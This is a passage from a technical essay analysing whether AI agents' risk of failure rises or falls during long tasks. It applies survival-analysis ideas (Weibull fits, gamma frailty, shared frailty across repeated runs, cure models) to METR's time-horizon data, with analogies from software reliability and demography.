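| Weibull | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 1 h 14 min (+9%) |

The adjustment brings the curves' 50% horizons closer together, which suggests that part of their disagreement came from errors in the task lengths. It also makes the Weibull curve steeper. The ratio of that curve's two horizons implies that κ rises from about 0.5 to about 0.66. These figures suggest that errors in human times explain some, but not all, of the gap between κ and 1.

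That conclusion is tentative. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contained, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. SIMEX also treats the errors in different tasks as independent. METR's January note raises the possibility of a systematic error, since most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If the experts who estimated the lengths of those tasks consistently set them too high, the curve would be stretched at its long end and κ would be too low, and SIMEX would not correct for this.

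### From κ below 1 to a falling risk

Ord's revised conclusion is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. A κ below 1 supports this only if several other things are true.

**The Weibull formula must describe the success curve well.** A Weibull hazard can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay constant. The hazard from Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve follows none of these patterns. It is close to zero for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, because these are about equally difficult for agents, and then increases. Occasional failures on trivial tasks also distort the Weibull fit, because the curve can match them only if the hazard is high at the very start, which requires a low κ.

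**The task lengths must be accurate.** Random errors alone can push κ below 1, even if the true hazard is constant.

**Human minutes must correspond to the agent's exposure to risk.** Some work that takes a person hours, such as routine calculation, can be done by an agent with one short program. If long tasks contain a larger share of this work, they give the agent fewer chances to make a mistake per human minute. The hazard per human minute will then fall with task length, even if the agent's risk per step stays constant.

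The difference in success rates between one-hour and eight-hour tasks measures the risk of failure in the last seven hours only if the first hour of the eight-hour task is as hard as a complete one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's data do not include the same task at two lengths, so analysts have to compare different tasks.

**All tasks of the same length must be equally hard for the agent.** The Weibull fit assigns every one-hour task the same chance of success. In practice, an agent may nearly always pass one of them and nearly always fail another. This mixture can produce a κ below 1 even if the hazard does not fall during any task.

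## How differences between tasks imitate a falling failure rate

Proschan (1963, reprinted 2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, studied the maintenance records of air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jet aircraft. Across the fleet, the failure rate seemed to fall the longer a system had run since its last breakdown. When Proschan examined each aircraft separately, he found that its failure rate was constant, but the rates differed between aircraft. Most of the long intervals without a breakdown came from the reliable aircraft, so the fleet's failure rate at long intervals was close to theirs.

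Demographers found the same effect in human mortality. *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (Vaupel, Manton and Stallard, 1979) defines frailty as an unobserved number that multiplies a person's hazard throughout life. At every age, someone with a frailty of 2 has twice the risk of death of someone with a frailty of 1. Frail people tend to die first, which leaves a more robust group of survivors, so the population's death rate rises more slowly with age than any individual's does. Standard calculations that ignore frailty therefore underestimate how fast individuals age. Similarly, an analyst who ignores differences between tasks will underestimate how fast an agent's risk of failure grows during a task.

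*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives further examples. The rate at which released convicts reoffend falls with time since release, but this could happen even if no individual's risk ever changed. In one calculation, 80% of a group have a constant hazard of 0.06 and 20% have a constant hazard of 0.01. The group's average hazard starts at 0.05 and approaches 0.01 as the high-risk members drop out. Divorce rates rise and then fall over the years of marriage. The same pattern appears if 5% of couples never divorce and the risk for all the others rises steadily, so it doesn't by itself show that couples who get through the early years grow closer.

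### Two kinds of task

Suppose that, for some agent, half of a benchmark's tasks have a hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a hazard of 2.0 per hour. Both hazards are constant, and the two kinds of task are equally common at every length. The agent's success rate on tasks of length t, in hours, is then

S(t) = ½e^(−0.1t) + ½e^(−2t)

The average hazard at each length weights 0.1 and 2.0 by each kind's share of the successes.

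| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Easy tasks' share of successes | Average hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.05 |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 37% | 66% | 72% | 0.63 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 14% | 52% | 87% | 0.35 |
| 3 hours | 74% | 0.2% | 37% | 99.7% | 0.11 |
| 8 hours | 45% | Almost 0% | 22% | Almost 100% | 0.10 |

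The average hazard falls by a factor of ten even though the hazard is constant within every task. The eight-hour tasks include as many hard ones as the one-hour tasks do, but the agent fails most of the hard one-hour tasks and nearly all of the hard three-hour tasks. Beyond three hours, nearly all of its successes are on easy tasks, so its overall success rate can fall only as fast as its success rate on easy tasks.

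A Weibull curve drawn through the success rates at one hour and three hours has κ = 0.38. By coincidence, this is almost the value Hamilton (2026) found for humans.

The reason the average hazard falls matters little for predicting the outcome of a run. A run that is still on course after three hours is almost certainly on an easy task, and its remaining risk is low. The reason matters more to someone who wants to change how the agent works. For example, a developer might split each eight-hour task into eight one-hour pieces and start the agent afresh on each. If the hazard is constant within each task, splitting leaves the success rate at 22%. If the hazard instead falls as the agent works, and each fresh start returns it to its high early level, splitting lowers the success rate to 0.52^8, or about 0.5%.

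Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, give a general formula for the size of the effect. At any moment,

change in the average hazard = average change in the individual hazards − variance of the individual hazards

where the averages and the variance cover only the survivors. In the example, the individual hazards don't change and their variance at the start is 0.95², or 0.90. The average hazard therefore begins by falling at a rate of 0.90 per hour, every hour. If the risk were rising within every task, the average could still fall, as long as the variance was larger than the average rise.

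Unobserved differences between tasks can make a hazard appear to fall but not to rise, because a variance is never negative. A rising average hazard would therefore be better evidence about individual tasks than a falling one, provided that tasks of different lengths have the same mix of difficulty.

### Gamma frailty and METR's curve

Real tasks vary more gradually. The usual model multiplies a common hazard λ(t) by a frailty Z, which differs between tasks and averages 1. If H(t) is the cumulative hazard for a task with frailty 1, the agent completes a task of length t and frailty z with probability exp(−zH(t)). The success rate at length t is the average of this probability over the distribution of Z.

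Vaupel and colleagues assumed that frailty follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities that can't be negative. With a mean of 1 and a variance of θ, its density is proportional to

z^(1/θ − 1) e^(−z/θ)

Multiplying the density by the chance of success, e^(−zH), gives

z^(1/θ − 1) e^(−z(1/θ + H))

This has the same form as before, except that the rate in the exponent has grown from 1/θ to 1/θ + H. The area under a curve of this form is proportional to the rate raised to the power −1/θ. Dividing the new area by the old one gives the average success rate:

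S(t) = ((1/θ + H) / (1/θ))^(−1/θ) = (1 + θH)^(−1/θ)

The average frailty of the tasks that the agent completes is 1/(1 + θH), which shrinks as tasks get longer. The average hazard is the common hazard multiplied by this figure:

λ(t) / (1 + θH(t))

If θ is close to zero, all tasks are about equally hard and S(t) approaches exp(−H), the ordinary survival function. If θ = 1 and the hazard is constant, H = λt and the success rate is

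S(t) = 1 / (1 + λt)

This is exactly METR's curve with a slope β of 1 and a 50% horizon of 1/λ, so an agent whose risk never changes during a task would produce this curve if frailty varied in this way. The model also implies that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. On tasks as long as the 50% horizon, the agent's chances of success would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so it would have less than a 10% chance on a tenth of these tasks and more than a 90% chance on another tenth.

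*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* derives the same curve by assuming that the hardest subtask decides the outcome. A slope near 1 is therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other.

Gamma frailty can also account for the gap between METR's horizons. Under a constant hazard, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is

T₅₀ / T₈₀ = (2^θ − 1) / (1.25^θ − 1)

The ratio is about 3.1 when tasks of the same length are equally hard, 4 when θ = 1, and 6 when θ is about 2.4. Kwa and colleagues found ratios between 4 and 6, which had seemed to be evidence against a constant hazard.

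### One curve, three kinds of hazard

With a constant hazard and gamma frailty, the curve is log-logistic only when θ = 1, which gives a slope of 1. Many agents have shallower slopes. Zhao proves that some distribution of constant hazards can produce each of these curves too. For any log-logistic curve with β no greater than 1,

S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) μ(dλ)

where μ is the distribution of the constant hazards λ across tasks. The proof relies on a theorem of Bernstein's, that a curve starting at 1 is a mixture of exponentials if its successive derivatives alternate in sign. If β is above 1, no such mixture exists, because the hazard of the log-logistic curve then rises at first and an average of constant hazards can't rise. Weibull curves with κ no greater than 1 are also mixtures of constant hazards.

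Zhao then lets the hazard change within each task, following a Weibull curve of shape k, with H(t) = (t/s)^k. The constant s sets the overall level of risk, and frailty may have any distribution that is the same at every task length. The result is

a log-logistic curve with slope β is possible if and only if k ≥ β

For a Weibull curve with shape κ, the condition is k ≥ κ.

The value of k can't be smaller than β. In terms of the cumulative hazard H, the log-logistic curve is 1/(1 + cH^(β/k)), where c is a constant. For small H, the average success rate falls from 1 at a rate equal to the average frailty. If k were smaller than β, the power β/k would be above 1 and the curve would start out flat. The average frailty would then be zero, and the agent would never fail.

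The table compares three values of k that Zhao uses to illustrate the result. All three produce the same log-logistic curve, with a slope of 0.8 and, in this example, a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Within-task shape k | Hazard during a task | Standard deviation of success rates among one-hour tasks | Success on a task with an even chance at one hour, if the same task lasted two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
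| 0.8 | Falls | 29 percentage points | 30% |
| 1 | Constant | 34 percentage points | 25% |
| 2 | Rises | 43 percentage points | 6% |

If risk rises more steeply within each task, tasks of the same length must differ more from one another to keep the overall curve unchanged. If an agent attempted each task only once, even an unlimited number of tasks would not show which row was correct.

Zhao also simulated an agent with a constant hazard on every task and fitted a Weibull curve to its results. The fitted κ was 0.53, lower than the values from which Ord inferred a falling hazard for leading models. A κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6.

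The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon shows which kinds of hazard within tasks are compatible with a fitted log-logistic curve. If the ratio is below a quarter, the slope β is below 1, and the hazard within tasks may fall, stay constant or rise. If the ratio is exactly a quarter, β is 1 and the hazard cannot fall. If the ratio is above a quarter, β is above 1 and the hazard must rise.

In Zhao's fits to METR's expanded suite, only one of 20 models has a slope above 1, compared with 15 of 32 on the original suite. Claude Opus 4.6 has a slope of about 0.61 on the expanded suite, and GPT-5 has a slope of 0.79, compared with 1.11 on the original. These are point estimates without margins of error, so a slope slightly above 1 is weak evidence that the hazard rises.

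METR's older published horizons are also a poor basis for this check. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), its software once penalised steep slopes, which generally lowered the 80% horizons of all models. The penalty made slopes look shallower than they were and so favoured a β below 1.

### True and spurious duration dependence

Economists face the same problem when they study unemployment. The longer people have been out of work, the less likely they are to find a job in the next month. Economists call this true duration dependence if unemployment itself reduces people's chances, perhaps because their skills fade or employers distrust a long gap. They call it spurious if the most employable people find jobs first. Helping people back to work early keeps their chances from falling only if the duration dependence is true.

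Recording more about each person can reduce the confusion. In a 1979 study of unemployed British workers, Tony Lancaster found that the apparent decline in the hazard weakened once the model included characteristics such as age. Statisticians call these recorded characteristics covariates. They explain some of the differences between people, which leaves less unexplained variation that could look like a falling hazard.

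Covariates can also reveal frailty that remains unexplained. Suppose a characteristic doubles the hazard of everyone who has it. Without frailty, the group with the characteristic has twice the average hazard of the other group at all times. With frailty, the high-risk group loses its frail members faster, so the two groups' average hazards converge. Vaupel and Missov give the ratio for gamma frailty:

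R(1 + θH) / (1 + RθH)

Here R is the true ratio of the hazards and H is the cumulative hazard of the low-risk group at average frailty. With R = 2 and θ = 1, the observed ratio is 2 at the start, 1.33 when H reaches 1 and 1.11 when H reaches 4. If every individual's hazard had instead fallen by the same proportion in both groups, the ratio would have stayed at 2.

Chris Elbers and Geert Ridder proved in 1982 that covariates can separate true from spurious duration dependence without assuming that frailty follows a gamma distribution, and James Heckman and Burton Singer gave another proof in 1984. Both proofs require that the covariates multiply the hazard and that frailty is unrelated to the covariates. Elbers and Ridder also assume that average frailty is finite, while Heckman and Singer limit how common extreme values of frailty can be.

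If frailty has a finite average, METR's curve is enough to show whether the hazard falls within each task, even without covariates. The probability of failing a very short task is then roughly the average frailty times H(t), which is proportional to t^k. On a log-logistic curve, that probability is proportional to t^β, so k must equal β. The slope β for Opus 4.6 is about 0.6, and because this is below 1, its hazard would fall within every task.

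That conclusion would rest on the shortest tasks, which are the least informative for this purpose. Agents' rare failures on trivial tasks may have little to do with length, and the log-logistic formula is only an approximation there. Replacing the most extreme frailties with large finite ones would make the average frailty finite, but would noticeably change the curve only for very short tasks. A mixture of constant hazards could still match the curve closely for all longer tasks. Extreme frailties are also not implausible for agents, because a capability wall is in effect a task with infinite frailty.

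The problem remains when we compare agents of different strength. If all agents share a slope, as in the logistic fit that predicts best in METR's comparison, every k of at least β fits all their curves at once. The difference between a weak agent and a strong one is then a constant factor in the hazard. An experiment might use a better covariate, such as a tool that the agent receives on a randomly chosen half of the tasks. Even then, the tool would have to reduce the risk by the same factor throughout every task, and the analyst would still need to restrict the frailty distribution.

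Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis*, shows that without such assumptions, analysts could not recover the distribution of individual hazards even if they knew the survival curve perfectly for every combination of covariates. Liu attributes this to each individual contributing at most one event time. Unlike a patient, who can die only once, an agent can attempt the same task many times.

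### Item-response models of difficulty

A single multiplier describes difficulty crudely, because it assumes that the hazard follows the same course in every task and that a hard task is harder from beginning to end. Neither assumption holds for the agent that fails only at randomly scattered impossible steps. Its hazard on a given task is zero until it reaches such a step, where failure is certain. The average hazard across tasks is constant, but multiplying a common hazard by a frailty can't reproduce the hazards of individual tasks.

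This objection limits Zhao's condition that k must be at least β to tasks whose hazards are multiples of a common curve. It doesn't support the claim that a falling curve means a falling risk, because the variance formula holds for individual hazards of any shape, and a more flexible description of difficulty allows even more ways to produce the same average.

Item-response models describe difficulty in another way. Educational testers developed them to score exams in which some questions are harder than others. The models estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Applied to agents, a basic version is

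ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the agent − slope × difficulty of the task

where p is the chance of success. The main practical difference from frailty is that all agents share the same difficulty score. If many other agents have failed a task, the model treats it as hard before a new agent attempts it.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model of this kind to METR's data. In the model, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of its length and also includes a random amount specific to that task. The random part was large, so many tasks were about as hard for agents as tasks several times longer or shorter.

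Moss therefore distinguishes two meanings of an 80% horizon. The typical horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks. Suppose an agent's odds of success on an average task are 4 to 1, or 80%. If its odds are ten times better on half of the tasks and ten times worse on the other half, its success rates are 98% and 29%, which average 63%. If the odds on an average task are even, the same variation gives 91% and 9%, which average 50%. Differences in difficulty shorten the marginal 80% horizon but leave the 50% horizon unchanged.

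For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 48 seconds, compared with METR's published 15 minutes. Moss first argued that METR had measured the typical horizon. In the comments on the post, METR staff replied that they fit their logistic curve to all tasks of each length, easy and hard, so its result is closer to the marginal horizon. Moss then withdrew the claim.

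The size of the marginal horizon remained in dispute. A similar model, built by a statistician who works with METR, put recent agents' marginal 80% horizons at about twice METR's published values. The statistician suspected that including tasks without human timings had made Moss's figures too low. When the length of such a task is wrong, the model treats the error as unusual difficulty. Some of the variation that frailty and item-response models attribute to differences between tasks may therefore be error in the task lengths.

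Nguyen and Fithian split difficulty into three parts: a flexible curve that depends on task length, an effect shared by all tasks in a family, and a remainder specific to each task. How much the last two vary can depend on task length. On all 12 of their measures, their model predicted results on unseen task families better than a shared-slope logistic curve did, although the margins of error were wide for most individual agents.

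They also found that a shared difficulty score and an ability score were not enough to describe an agent's chances on a task. Two agents of equal ability can find different tasks hard, so the model includes extra variation for each pairing of agent and task. This supports the objection that one number can't capture a task's difficulty for every agent. But the extra variation hardly changes the ranking of agents. After rescaling, the ability scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, with a squared correlation of 0.996.

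Neither item-response model describes what happens during a run. Each gives an eight-hour task one difficulty score, whether the agent is most likely to fail in the first minute or the last.

The frailty model can take a similar form. Taking logarithms twice in the formula for the chance of success gives

ln(−ln p) = ln Z + k ln t − k ln s

The first term is the task's hidden difficulty, and the second is the effect of its length. Here, k measures how much harder a longer task is than a shorter one with the same frailty. Interpreting k as the change in risk during a single run also requires the prefix assumption.

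## What repeated runs of the same task reveal

An agent's runs at the same task all have the same difficulty, so the more often they end the same way, the more the tasks must differ in difficulty. A curve of success rate against task length doesn't show how much tasks of the same length differ, because it averages over them.

### Runs that share a difficulty

In a shared frailty model, every member of a group has the same unobserved multiplier on its hazard, and nothing else links their outcomes. According to *Time to first antenatal care visit among pregnant women in Ethiopia*, an early use of the model was to study chronic disease in families. For AI agents, a group consists of one agent's runs of one task.

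Let p be the agent's chance of success on a task. Two independent runs of that task both succeed with probability p². For a randomly chosen task, the chance is the average, E[p²]. By the definition of variance, this is the sum already used to compare agents A and B:

E[p²] = (E[p])² + Var(p)

The probability that two runs of the same task both succeed is therefore at least the square of the average success rate, and equals it only if every task has the same p. The same inequality, E[p^r] ≥ (E[p])^r, holds for any number of runs r, because p^r curves upwards as p increases.

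Agent researchers call the chance that all of several runs of a task succeed pass^k. This section uses r for the number of runs, because k already denotes the shape of the hazard within a task. τ-bench introduced the measure in 2024. On that benchmark, GPT-4o passed 61% of single runs but passed all eight runs on only about a quarter of the tasks. If the tasks had been equally hard, that share would have been even lower, at 0.61^8, or about 2%.

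*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis tasks, provides a newer example. GLM-5.3-Flash attempted each of 48 tasks three times. It succeeded at least once on 54% of them and all three times on 31%. If the tasks had been equally hard, the 54% figure would imply a success rate of 23% per attempt, and the agent would have succeeded all three times on only 1% of tasks.

To estimate p² for one task, an analyst takes every possible pair of runs and counts the share in which both succeeded. Eight runs form 28 pairs. If six of the runs succeeded, 15 pairs contain two successes, and the estimate is 54%. Squaring the observed rate of 6/8 would give 56%, which is too high on average because it includes chance variation in the observed rate. For c successes in n runs, the general formula is

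C(c, r) / C(n, r)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r runs from n. Wang and colleagues point out that the formula is valid only if earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones. If an agent deletes a customer's record in its first run, the testers must restore it before the second.

Many evaluations don't collect data from repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran 500 tasks ten times each, criticises related work for reporting only the single-run success rate and too often estimating it from one run per task.

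### Independent programs that fail together

Software engineers derived the same formula in the 1980s for a different purpose. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the system uses the majority answer. The control system for the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs and disconnected itself if they disagreed. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in 100 million.

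*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs can fail together even when they are written separately. For each input, let θ be the proportion of programmers whose program would get it wrong. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on a random input with probability E[θ²], which exceeds the (E[θ])² predicted by independence by the variance of θ. For repeated agent runs, each task corresponds to an input and each run to a programmer. Failures are therefore independent between runs only if every task is equally hard, and a low failure rate doesn't make that any more likely.

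The effect can be large even when θ is small. Eckhardt and Lee invented a plausible distribution in which programs fail on one input in 5,000 on average and no more than 10% of programmers get any given input wrong. Bringing the system's failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs under this distribution, compared with five if programs failed independently. If most programmers get a particular input wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to get it wrong.

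Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment and was then run on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

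The most likely reason is that parts of the problem were hard for everyone, since the students named very similar parts as the most difficult. Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and earlier testing had caught the one-off mistakes and left the common ones. Their result comes from a single, fairly small program, and they caution that it may not extend to others.

Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail together. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the affected programs, but only eight tests made more than one of them fail. Likewise, when two runs of an agent agree, the pass/fail record shows how hard the task is but not whether both runs made the same error.

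A later paper, *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extends the model to teams that use different development methods, and finds that this diversity reduces joint failures. The covariance between the two methods' failure rates replaces the variance of θ in the formula, and it is small if the methods tend to fail on different inputs. The same formula applies when two different agents attempt the same task. Only repeated runs of the same agent show how much its success rate varies between tasks.

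### Two runs as one longer task

Zhao shows that the agreement between runs can also reveal k, the shape of the hazard within a task, which the success curve leaves open. In the frailty model, an agent completes a task of length t and frailty Z with probability exp(−ZH(t)). It succeeds in all of r independent runs with probability

exp(−ZH(t))^r = exp(−rZH(t))

Running a task r times is therefore as risky as running, once, a task with r times the cumulative hazard. If the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve, H(t) = (t/s)^k, and multiplying H by r is the same as multiplying t by r^(1/k):

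r(t/s)^k = (r^(1/k)t/s)^k

This holds whatever the value of Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks. The chance that r runs all succeed is

S(r^(1/k)·t)

where S is the ordinary single-run success curve. The distribution of frailty can take any form, as long as it is the same at every task length.

With a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task are as risky as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, two one-hour runs are safer than one two-hour run, because neither reaches the riskier second hour. If the hazard falls, two one-hour runs are riskier, because the agent goes through the riskier first hour twice. The table applies this to an agent with a slope β of 0.8 and a 50% horizon of one hour, so all three rows have the same single-run curve.

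| Within-task shape k | Task as risky as two one-hour runs | Two runs both succeed | Eight runs all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (falling hazard) | 2 h 23 min | 33% | 11% |
| 1 (constant) | 2 h | 36% | 16% |
| 2 (rising) | 1 h 25 min | 43% | 30% |

If the agent either always or never solved each task, both percentages would be 50%, which is the limit as k grows without bound.

To estimate k, Zhao fits a logistic curve to the single-run success rates, then shifts it along the task-length axis until it matches the rate at which two runs of the same task both succeed. The shift, measured in doublings of task length, equals 1/k. A shift of one doubling indicates a constant hazard, and a shorter shift indicates a rising one.

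Inferring the direction of the hazard doesn't require the Weibull formula. For any common hazard, the distance between the curves is how much longer a task must be to have twice the cumulative hazard. If the hazard never rises, the task must be at least twice as long, so a distance clearly below one doubling means that the hazard rises at some point. Zhao's estimator still assumes, however, that the single-run curve is log-logistic.

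Economists found a similar way to resolve their dispute over unemployment. Bo Honoré showed in 1993 that data on several spells of unemployment per person can separate true from spurious duration dependence without assuming a limit on how common extreme frailties are. An agent's runs contain less information than those spells, because every run of a task has the same length and the record includes only whether it passed.

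### METR's data with the runs kept together

Nguyen and Fithian grouped runs by agent and task and found that 83% of these sets were unanimous, either all passes or all failures. About 60% would have been unanimous if runs were independent and success depended only on the agent and the task's length. A unanimous set doesn't imply that the agent's chance of success was 0 or 1, since an agent with a 97% chance on a task would pass all eight runs 78% of the time.

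This agreement limits how much extra runs improve an estimate of a time horizon. If the outcomes of two runs of a task have a correlation of 0.5, eight runs of that task provide about as much information about the average success rate as 1.8 runs on separate tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model therefore gives less weight to each run when an agent has attempted the same task many times. Estimating k, however, requires repeated runs.

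Zhao estimated k from both public releases of METR's data, which contain about 41,600 runs on the original suite and 24,000 on the expanded one. The table counts the frontier models whose 95% interval for k lies entirely above 1. A frontier model here is one with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The totals vary because some selections leave too little data for an estimate.

| Data used | Original suite | Expanded suite |
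|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| All tasks, equally weighted | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks timed on humans | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated lengths | – | 0 of 6 |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate of k is 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4. The model's slope of 0.61 is consistent with any k of at least 0.61, so nearly all the evidence for a rising hazard comes from the repeated runs. In Zhao's fit, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 11 hours, and it has a 50% chance of succeeding in both of two runs on tasks of about 7 hours 40 minutes. If the hazard were constant, that second task length would be five and a half hours.

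The estimates are imprecise. GPT-5 has a k of 3.7 on the original suite and 2.2 on the expanded one. The two suites also share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests.

The result for tasks timed on humans is the most serious weakness. It may be partly due to a loss of data, since METR timed people on few of the longest tasks, where strong models fail most. But the estimates also changed depending on which tasks were included. Across all eligible models on the expanded suite, the median k is about 1.5 with all tasks, 1.3 with only human-timed tasks and 1.0 with only the others. Combining the two groups can distort k if their shares change with task length, as they do in METR's suite. In two of Zhao's artificial examples, a changing mix of tasks turned a true k of 2 into estimates of 3.1 and 1.4.

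In more than 600 combinations of model and task selection, Zhao found no interval for k that lay entirely below 1. Repeated runs therefore don't support Ord's conclusion that the hazard falls during a task, though they don't disprove it for every model. The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker. Using k to describe how the hazard changes during a run also requires the prefix assumption.

Two other analyses of METR's repeated runs agree with this. Zhao describes an anonymous manuscript, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact* (2026), that estimated the distribution of frailty without assuming a formula for it. Its Weibull shape parameters were above 1 after this correction.

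In *The reliability gap* (2026), Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría compared the 50% horizon for a single run with the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. Zhao reports that the four-run length was shorter by a factor of 2.33 on the original suite and 2.39 on the expanded one, averaged over models. Merlet Echavarría presented this as a gap in reliability and did not estimate hazards. In the frailty model, the factor is 4^(1/k), so k is about 1.6. With a constant hazard, the factor would be 4. All three analyses rely on METR's data, so any flaw in those data could affect them all.

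### Other reasons for runs to agree

Runs of a task can agree for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. Runs launched together may share an overloaded server or a broken tool, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) also lists a common prompt template and the state of a cache. These shared conditions make it more likely that both runs in a pair succeed, so tasks appear to differ more than they do and the estimate of k is too high. In Zhao's example, a leftover correlation of 0.1 between runs produces an estimate of 2.7 when the true value is 2.

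Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches at least an hour apart. On the original suite, the intervals for all five frontier models remained above 1. On the expanded suite, only five frontier models had enough such pairs, and the intervals for three of them remained above 1. The interval for Opus 4.6 was now consistent with a constant hazard.

Runs from the same batch did not agree noticeably more often than runs from different batches. This is weak evidence against extra correlation within batches, because in Zhao's simulations a true extra correlation of 0.1 was detected no more than 13% of the time. However, the correlation would have to be at least 0.26 to lower any frontier model's estimate on the expanded suite to 1. Comparing batches also cannot remove an influence that affects all of them, such as a prompt template.

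A poorly fitting success curve can also produce spurious agreement between runs. If the curve predicts a 50% success rate for a group of easy tasks whose true rate is 80%, their runs will seem to succeed together more often than they should. Similarly, Balan and Putter (2019), in *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data*, found that in medical data with small groups, an effect that changes over time can be mistaken for shared frailty.

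METR's tasks also have unequal numbers of runs. This isn't a problem in itself, because the count of successful pairs gives an unbiased estimate of p² for any task with at least two runs. It becomes one if the number of runs depends on how hard the task is. Zhao calculated two cases in which this makes a constant hazard (k = 1) appear to fall. The estimate of k drops to 0.87 if a task's chance of entering the analysis equals the agent's chance of failing it, as might happen when testers rerun failures, and to 0.58 if it equals the agent's chance of success.

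Filtering tasks by outcome has a similar effect. Benchmark designers may drop tasks that every model solves, which no longer distinguish between models, and tasks that no model solves, which may be broken. But runs agree most on these tasks. In an example with a true k of 1, removing both kinds lowered the estimate to 0.59. In simulations based on METR's actual tasks and run counts, each of the two filters Zhao tried biased the estimate of k downwards, while the unfiltered estimates were nearly unbiased.

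Errors in the human times probably lower the estimate of k as well. If each recorded length is the true length multiplied by a random error, the two curves appear further apart than they are. Zhao's correction for this, again using SIMEX, raised the median k of frontier models from 1.9 to 2.3 on the expanded suite and from 2.6 to 2.9 on the original. But if the true lengths scatter around the recorded ones, as they might when an expert assigns the same round number to many tasks, the original estimate was not biased and the correction goes too far. METR's pass/fail data are not enough to tell which kind of error is present.

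### Tasks that no run solves

Medical statisticians have a model for people who will never experience the event under study. Some cancer patients relapse after treatment, while others are cured and never will. *Cure rate estimation with insufficient follow-up* traces the standard cure model to Boag in 1949, with a later modification by Berkson and Gage in 1952. If π is the share of patients who are cured and S_u is the survival function of the rest, then

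S(t) = π + (1 − π)S_u(t)

In a cure model, the survival curve levels off at π, the fraction of patients who are cured, instead of falling to zero. Cured patients have a frailty of zero. The direct equivalent for an agent would be tasks that it never fails, however long they are. The log-logistic and Weibull curves both fall to zero, so neither allows for such a group.

For capability walls, the model has to be turned round. The event is now the agent's first success at a task, and the number of runs takes the place of time. The group that never experiences the event consists of the tasks the agent cannot solve. If w is their share, the proportion of tasks still unsolved after n runs is

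w + (1 − w)E[(1 − p)^n]

where the average covers the tasks that the agent can solve. As n grows, the second term shrinks to zero and the proportion levels off at w.

It is hard to know when the survival curve has levelled off. *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* explains that when observation is cut short, cured patients can't be distinguished from patients who have yet to relapse. The height of the plateau therefore estimates the cured share only if the study has run long enough.

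Eight runs are a very small sample. An agent that fails all eight could still have a success chance of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues sort tasks into those an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never, but an agent that fails a task ten times out of ten could still have a success chance of up to 26%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes 299 failures in a row.

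Combining tasks gives a tighter upper limit on their average success rate. On 18 *DMAIC-Bench* tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each task, for a total of 54 failures. The upper limit on the success rate for any one of these tasks is 63%, but the limit on the average over all 18 is 5.4% at the same confidence. This limit holds even if the tasks differ in difficulty, though the agent could still have a much higher success rate on a few of them.

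The tasks that an agent solves only once or twice also suggest how many solvable tasks it failed every time by chance. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks eight times each. It solves seven tasks exactly once, seven exactly twice, and so on up to eight times, and never solves the other 44. If success rates on the solvable tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, about seven of those 44 are solvable tasks that the agent failed by chance. That leaves about 37 tasks that the agent apparently can't solve.

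The number 37 depends on the assumption that success rates are spread evenly down to zero. If the agent had a 1% chance on each of those 37 tasks, it would fail all eight runs on about 34 of them and succeed once on the other three, a difference too small to detect. With 300 runs per task, the agent would solve about 35 of the 37 at least once, but tasks with a chance of one in 100,000 would still look impossible.

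## Whether a long task is a short task continued

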